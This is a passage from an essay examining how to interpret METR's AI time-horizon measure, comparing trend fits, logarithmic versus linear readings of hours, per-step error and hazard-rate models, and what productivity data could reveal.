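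Hours also have a true zero, so a four-hour task takes four times as long as a one-hour task. Gregory Lewis uses temperature to explain why this matters. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary. The Epoch Capabilities Index also has an arbitrary zero. Epoch AI originally gave GPT-5 a value of 2.7 and now gives it 150, only because it changed the scale. A raw score does have a true zero, but the ratio of two scores only compares the numbers of tasks passed.

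Measuring in hours also lets forecasters ask about abilities that no current test can measure. In his January note for METR, Thomas Kwa says the original study's two most important results are the long-run growth rate and the year when a straight-line extrapolation reaches a one-month horizon, 2030. Nobody could forecast that date from a chart of scores, because scores can't go above 100%.

### Four trends through the same data

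Extrapolating a trend requires assuming its shape, and METR's data are consistent with several. Moss (2026) reanalysed version 1.1 with a Bayesian item-response model in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Unlike METR, Moss estimated the AI models' abilities and the trend together. In his model, a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of its human time, plus a random amount, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. The AI models' abilities follow one of four trends over time.

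Moss then calculated when each trend would reach a 50% horizon of one month and one of 125 years. The second is a threshold that the forecasting group AI Futures has linked to fully automated coding. The table gives his average dates, with 95% credible intervals:

| Trend in ability | Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
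| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | Can be slower or faster than exponential; the fit came out faster | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve with a ceiling | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

All four trends fit the past about equally well. Moss compared them by how much probability each gives to results left out of the fit, and their totals differed by at most about 6 points on a logarithmic scale. Only the straight line has a constant doubling time, estimated at 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1). He also tried a trend in which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data did not narrow down that date.

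Kwa replied that METR has data going back to 2019 and guessed that some of these trends would fit the early models badly. Moss added the older models, and the trends were still within about 3 points of each other, though he noted that no single smooth trend fits the bend in the data well. Tomas Korenblit later fitted a straight line with one bend, which Moss had skipped because of the computing time. The bend fell in early 2024, and this trend got 64% of the weight when Korenblit combined it with the others. The data therefore favour some descriptions of the past over others, but they can't show whether the line will bend again.

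Kwa thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential. An AI that could do anything people can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. But he warns that forecasts depend heavily on how quickly growth speeds up. In the AI Futures model, changing only this assumption can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

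Percentage scores would hide this disagreement. On the idealised suite, a one-month horizon corresponds to a score of 97% and a 125-year horizon to 99.98%, so all three of the trends that keep rising would look like scores approaching 100%. Measuring in hours shows how far apart the forecasts are, though it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

Moss's dates are also more uncertain than his intervals suggest, because he treated the human times as exact. This matters even more for the 80% horizon. He distinguishes an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length from an 80% success rate over all tasks of that length, where unusually hard tasks pull the average down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is 21 minutes by the first definition and less than one minute by the second. Moss took METR's figure of 15 minutes to be roughly an estimate of the first kind and far too optimistic.

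Kwa and Alex Barry replied that METR's curve is closer to the second kind because it uses results from both easy and hard tasks. Moss accepted that he had misdescribed it. Barry's Bayesian model, which also averages over all tasks, gave recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because he had included tasks whose lengths researchers had only estimated, so that errors in the estimates looked like differences in difficulty.

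### Lewis's case against reading hours literally

Lewis accepts that the horizon has grown exponentially, but suggests that the exponential may come from people. Suppose the time a person needs for a task depends on its difficulty, d, and the person's ability, a, as follows:

log t = d − a

If each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time humans need by the same factor, an AI that succeeds half the time on tasks of difficulty D has a horizon of h = e^(D − a), where a is a constant. When D rises by the same amount every year, h grows exponentially.

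He has some evidence for this. Psychologists find that people's completion times are roughly lognormal on tasks ranging from reaction tests to untimed online exams, and that more able people tend to be faster by a constant factor. METR's human times vary in much the same way. The formula also implies that a task's length depends on who is timed. If METR had timed slower people, a two-hour task might have become a four-hour task, and every horizon would have doubled without changing the growth rate.

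But lognormal times don't prove the formula. They describe how much people differ on the same task, whereas Lewis needs to know how time increases from one task to a harder one. Testing that requires a scale of difficulty that doesn't already depend on human time. (Korenblit found that METR's human times have heavier tails than a lognormal distribution, but this doesn't affect the argument much either way.)

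Difficulty for AI provides such a scale. Fithian and Drew Nguyen found that it rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which fits Lewis's formula. However, they measure difficulty by changes in the log-odds of success, and Lewis argues that choosing log-odds is itself a convention. He concludes that the calculations work with either a doubling or an extra hour as the unit of progress, and that people have to decide on other grounds which is more natural.

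#### One step bigger than all the rest

Lewis prefers to count doublings mainly because counting minutes gives an implausible result. He gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, one new version of Claude would have added 426 units of it, more than the 293 produced by everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

The jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks much less strange when measured in doublings. The time horizon doubled about 13 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and Opus 4.5, then 1.3 times between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The new version therefore added about a tenth as much as all the progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

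The estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon is probably too high, but a better one wouldn't remove the problem, because on any steady exponential each doubling adds as many minutes as the horizon had before it. Lewis finds the same pattern among older models with tighter error bars, where the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large, in minutes, as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Multiplying all the horizons by a constant, to allow for messier work or a different success rate, doesn't help either, since every step shrinks by the same factor.

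People are hard to place on this scale too. According to Ord, the human participants in METR's original data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon, which is eight times as long, but few people would call it eight times as good a software engineer. Some participants failed because they quit early or lacked the right expertise, so the 90-minute figure isn't a clean measure of what professionals can do.

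These examples rely on intuition, which Lewis admits might be wrong. Our senses respond to light and sound roughly logarithmically, and we might perceive ability the same way. But METR offered the horizon partly because it was intuitive, so its unintuitive consequences count against reading it literally. Analysts often take the logarithm of the horizon anyway. Epoch AI, for example, does so before fitting trends to METR's horizons, so that progress is roughly linear.

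#### Kwa's replies

Kwa's shopping trip example shows why the time people need for a task might grow exponentially with its complexity, which is a good reason for METR to space its tasks logarithmically. But the example also supports Lewis, because an AI that moved up one level of complexity a year would improve steadily by that measure while its horizon grew exponentially.

His other reply drops the claim that hours track usefulness. An agent with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but Kwa writes in a note for METR that it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each problem will take a person longer to sort out. Suppose a project needs 16 interventions of 15 minutes each, plus two hours of a person's time to set up the work and check the result, for a total of six hours. If an agent with twice the horizon needs only eight interventions but each takes 22 minutes, the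 total falls to just under five hours. The person then gets through the work about 1.2 times as fast, which is in line with Kwa's guess.

He adds that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating, especially where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. For that kind of work, doubling a 50% horizon might make no practical difference.

### Small errors and long tasks

Lewis's formula makes long tasks harder. Long tasks could also just have more steps, with each step as easy as before. If one error ruins the task and each step independently goes wrong with probability ε, the number of steps an agent can complete with probability q is

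n = ln q / ln(1 − ε)

Cutting the error rate per step from 2% to 1% raises n, the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without error, from about 34 to 69. If each step takes a person two minutes, the horizon goes from about 1 hour 9 minutes to 2 hours 18 minutes.

The same progress looks different depending on what one measures:

| Errors per step | Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Success on a 69-step task |
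|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96% | 17 | 6% |
| 2% | 98% | 34 | 25% |
| 1% | 99% | 69 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 138 | 71% |
| 0.25% | 99.75% | 277 | 84% |

The feasible task length doubles with each improvement, even though single-step accuracy rises by two points, then one, then a half. Someone testing only single steps might conclude that progress was running out. Tests of 69-step tasks would show rapid gains that begin to slow near the end.

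*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) works backwards from this. If the feasible length starts at one step and doubles t times, the accuracy needed per step is 2^(−1/2ᵗ), which is 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98% for t = 0 to 5. Each doubling needs a smaller gain in accuracy than the last, so flattening scores on short tasks are not evidence that longer tasks will stay out of reach.

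Under this mechanism, the exponential comes from the AI rather than from the people. Longer real tasks probably have both more steps and harder ones. Even if the mechanism were exactly right, we could still measure ability by the number of times the error rate has halved, which rises in a straight line.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The formula assumes that an agent is as likely to make a fatal mistake late in a task as early on. Ord proposed in a 2025 paper that this was roughly true of METR's data, which would make an agent's 50% horizon a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance on a one-day task would have a 25% chance on a two-day task.

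Ord withdrew this claim in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task. The chance of success at length t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the length scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, mostly 0.6 to 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a half-life after all.

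With k at 0.6, an agent with a one-hour horizon has a 35% chance of completing a two-hour task, compared with 25% under the constant rate. But its chance of completing a 15-minute task is only 74%, compared with 84%. The difference is larger at high success rates. Hamilton's curve fits about as well as METR's logistic curve, and each fits better for seven models, but Ord calculates that Hamilton's curve makes the 99% horizon 20 times shorter. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

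Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that Hamilton's fits don't show falling failure rates either. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. At one hour, it passes 84% of the first kind and 6% of the second, an average of 45%. At two hours, it passes 71% and 0.4%, an average of about 36%. A single constant failure rate that gave 45% at one hour would give 20% at two hours. The failure rate is constant on every task, but it seems to fall because nearly all the longer tasks the agent passes are of the easier kind. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

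Zhao proves that a logistic curve with a slope below 1 is compatible with constant, falling or rising failure rates. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish these cases. If the rate is constant, passing a task twice in a row is as hard as passing one task twice as long, so the horizon for two successes should be half the ordinary horizon. In METR's data for the strongest models, it was typically shorter by a factor of only 1.3 or 1.4. Under Zhao's assumptions, this is evidence against constant or falling rates for the five strongest models on the original suite.

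The assumptions are strong, though, and the data can't confirm them. On version 1.1, the evidence disappears with only the tasks that have measured human times. Even where it holds, it could mean either that agents become more error-prone as they work or that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time. Zhao says that telling these apart would require experiments with the same task at several lengths. So METR's curves can't show whether the step formula describes what happens inside a task, although the formula remains a possible reason for the exponential.

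### Measures with a ceiling and measures without

In the table of error rates, the same improvements slow to a halt by one measure and double without limit by another. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask what this implies for competition between AI developers. They compare a leader whose spending on training grows exponentially with a follower on a fixed budget. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms help both, but the leader improves faster.

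They prove that on any measure with an upper limit, the gap between the two developers eventually closes because both end up close to the limit. On a measure without a limit, the gap persists unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, which is extremely slow. The time horizon has no limit, and studies suggest that it follows a power law in computing power, so the leader keeps pulling ahead.

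An invented case shows how both results can come from the same two models. Let both developers start with a one-hour horizon, let the leader's double twice as often, and give both success curves a slope of 0.7:

| Follower's horizon | Leader's horizon | Gap in horizon | Gap in success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours | 11 points |
| 4 hours | 16 hours | 12 hours | 15 points |
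| 16 hours | 256 hours | 240 hours | 11 points |
| 64 hours | 4,096 hours | 4,032 hours | 5 points |

Fogelson and colleagues say the right measure depends on what someone values, and describe two software engineers. The first has to check an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. Success can't exceed 100%, so this engineer will eventually see little difference between the leader and the follower. The second wants to hand over the longest possible task at an acceptable risk of failure, and will keep preferring the leader.

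The choice also matters for policy. Restricting a rival's access to chips delays a dangerous ability if the ability only has to reach a fixed level, but can preserve a lasting gap if more of the ability is always better. On this view, neither the score nor the horizon is the true measure of capability, and better statistics alone won't let one replace the other.

### Evidence that could favour one scale

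Measured productivity could show which scale better tracks usefulness for a particular kind of work. Lewis summarises METR's studies of software developers as going from a 20% loss of productivity to a 20% gain, with many caveats, while the best horizons rose from about one hour to about five. That is 40 percentage points over 2.3 doublings, which works out to about 17 points per doubling or 10 points per extra hour.

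At a 20-hour horizon, the gain would be about 55% if it rises equally with each of the two further doublings, but 170% if it rises equally with each of the 15 further hours. We can't tell which is right from two measurements, particularly because the developers, their tools and their working habits changed between studies. Lewis suggests that developers may have used some of the early benefit to make their work more pleasant instead of faster, which a productivity study would miss.

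Kwa says that converting horizons into speed-ups requires much more detailed records than METR's tests provide. Researchers would need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves, for tasks of various lengths and agents with various horizons. He suggests collecting these data from screen recordings or the logs of coding tools.

Broader economic figures are mixed so far. Lewis notes that AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, while effects on employment remain hard to see. Fogelson and colleagues consider revenue especially important, because developers can keep increasing spending on training only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt new tools, so it could grow exponentially for years after models stopped improving.

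A cleaner test would randomly give developers agents with horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours during the same months, so that changes in habits couldn't explain the results. If usefulness rises in proportion to the horizon in hours, the step from 4 to 16 should help four times as much as the step from 1 to 4. If it rises by the same amount with each doubling, the two steps should help equally. They should also help almost equally if usefulness rises in proportion to the raw score, which gains 10 points and then 8.5 on the idealised suite, so those last two possibilities would be hard to distinguish even with this experiment.
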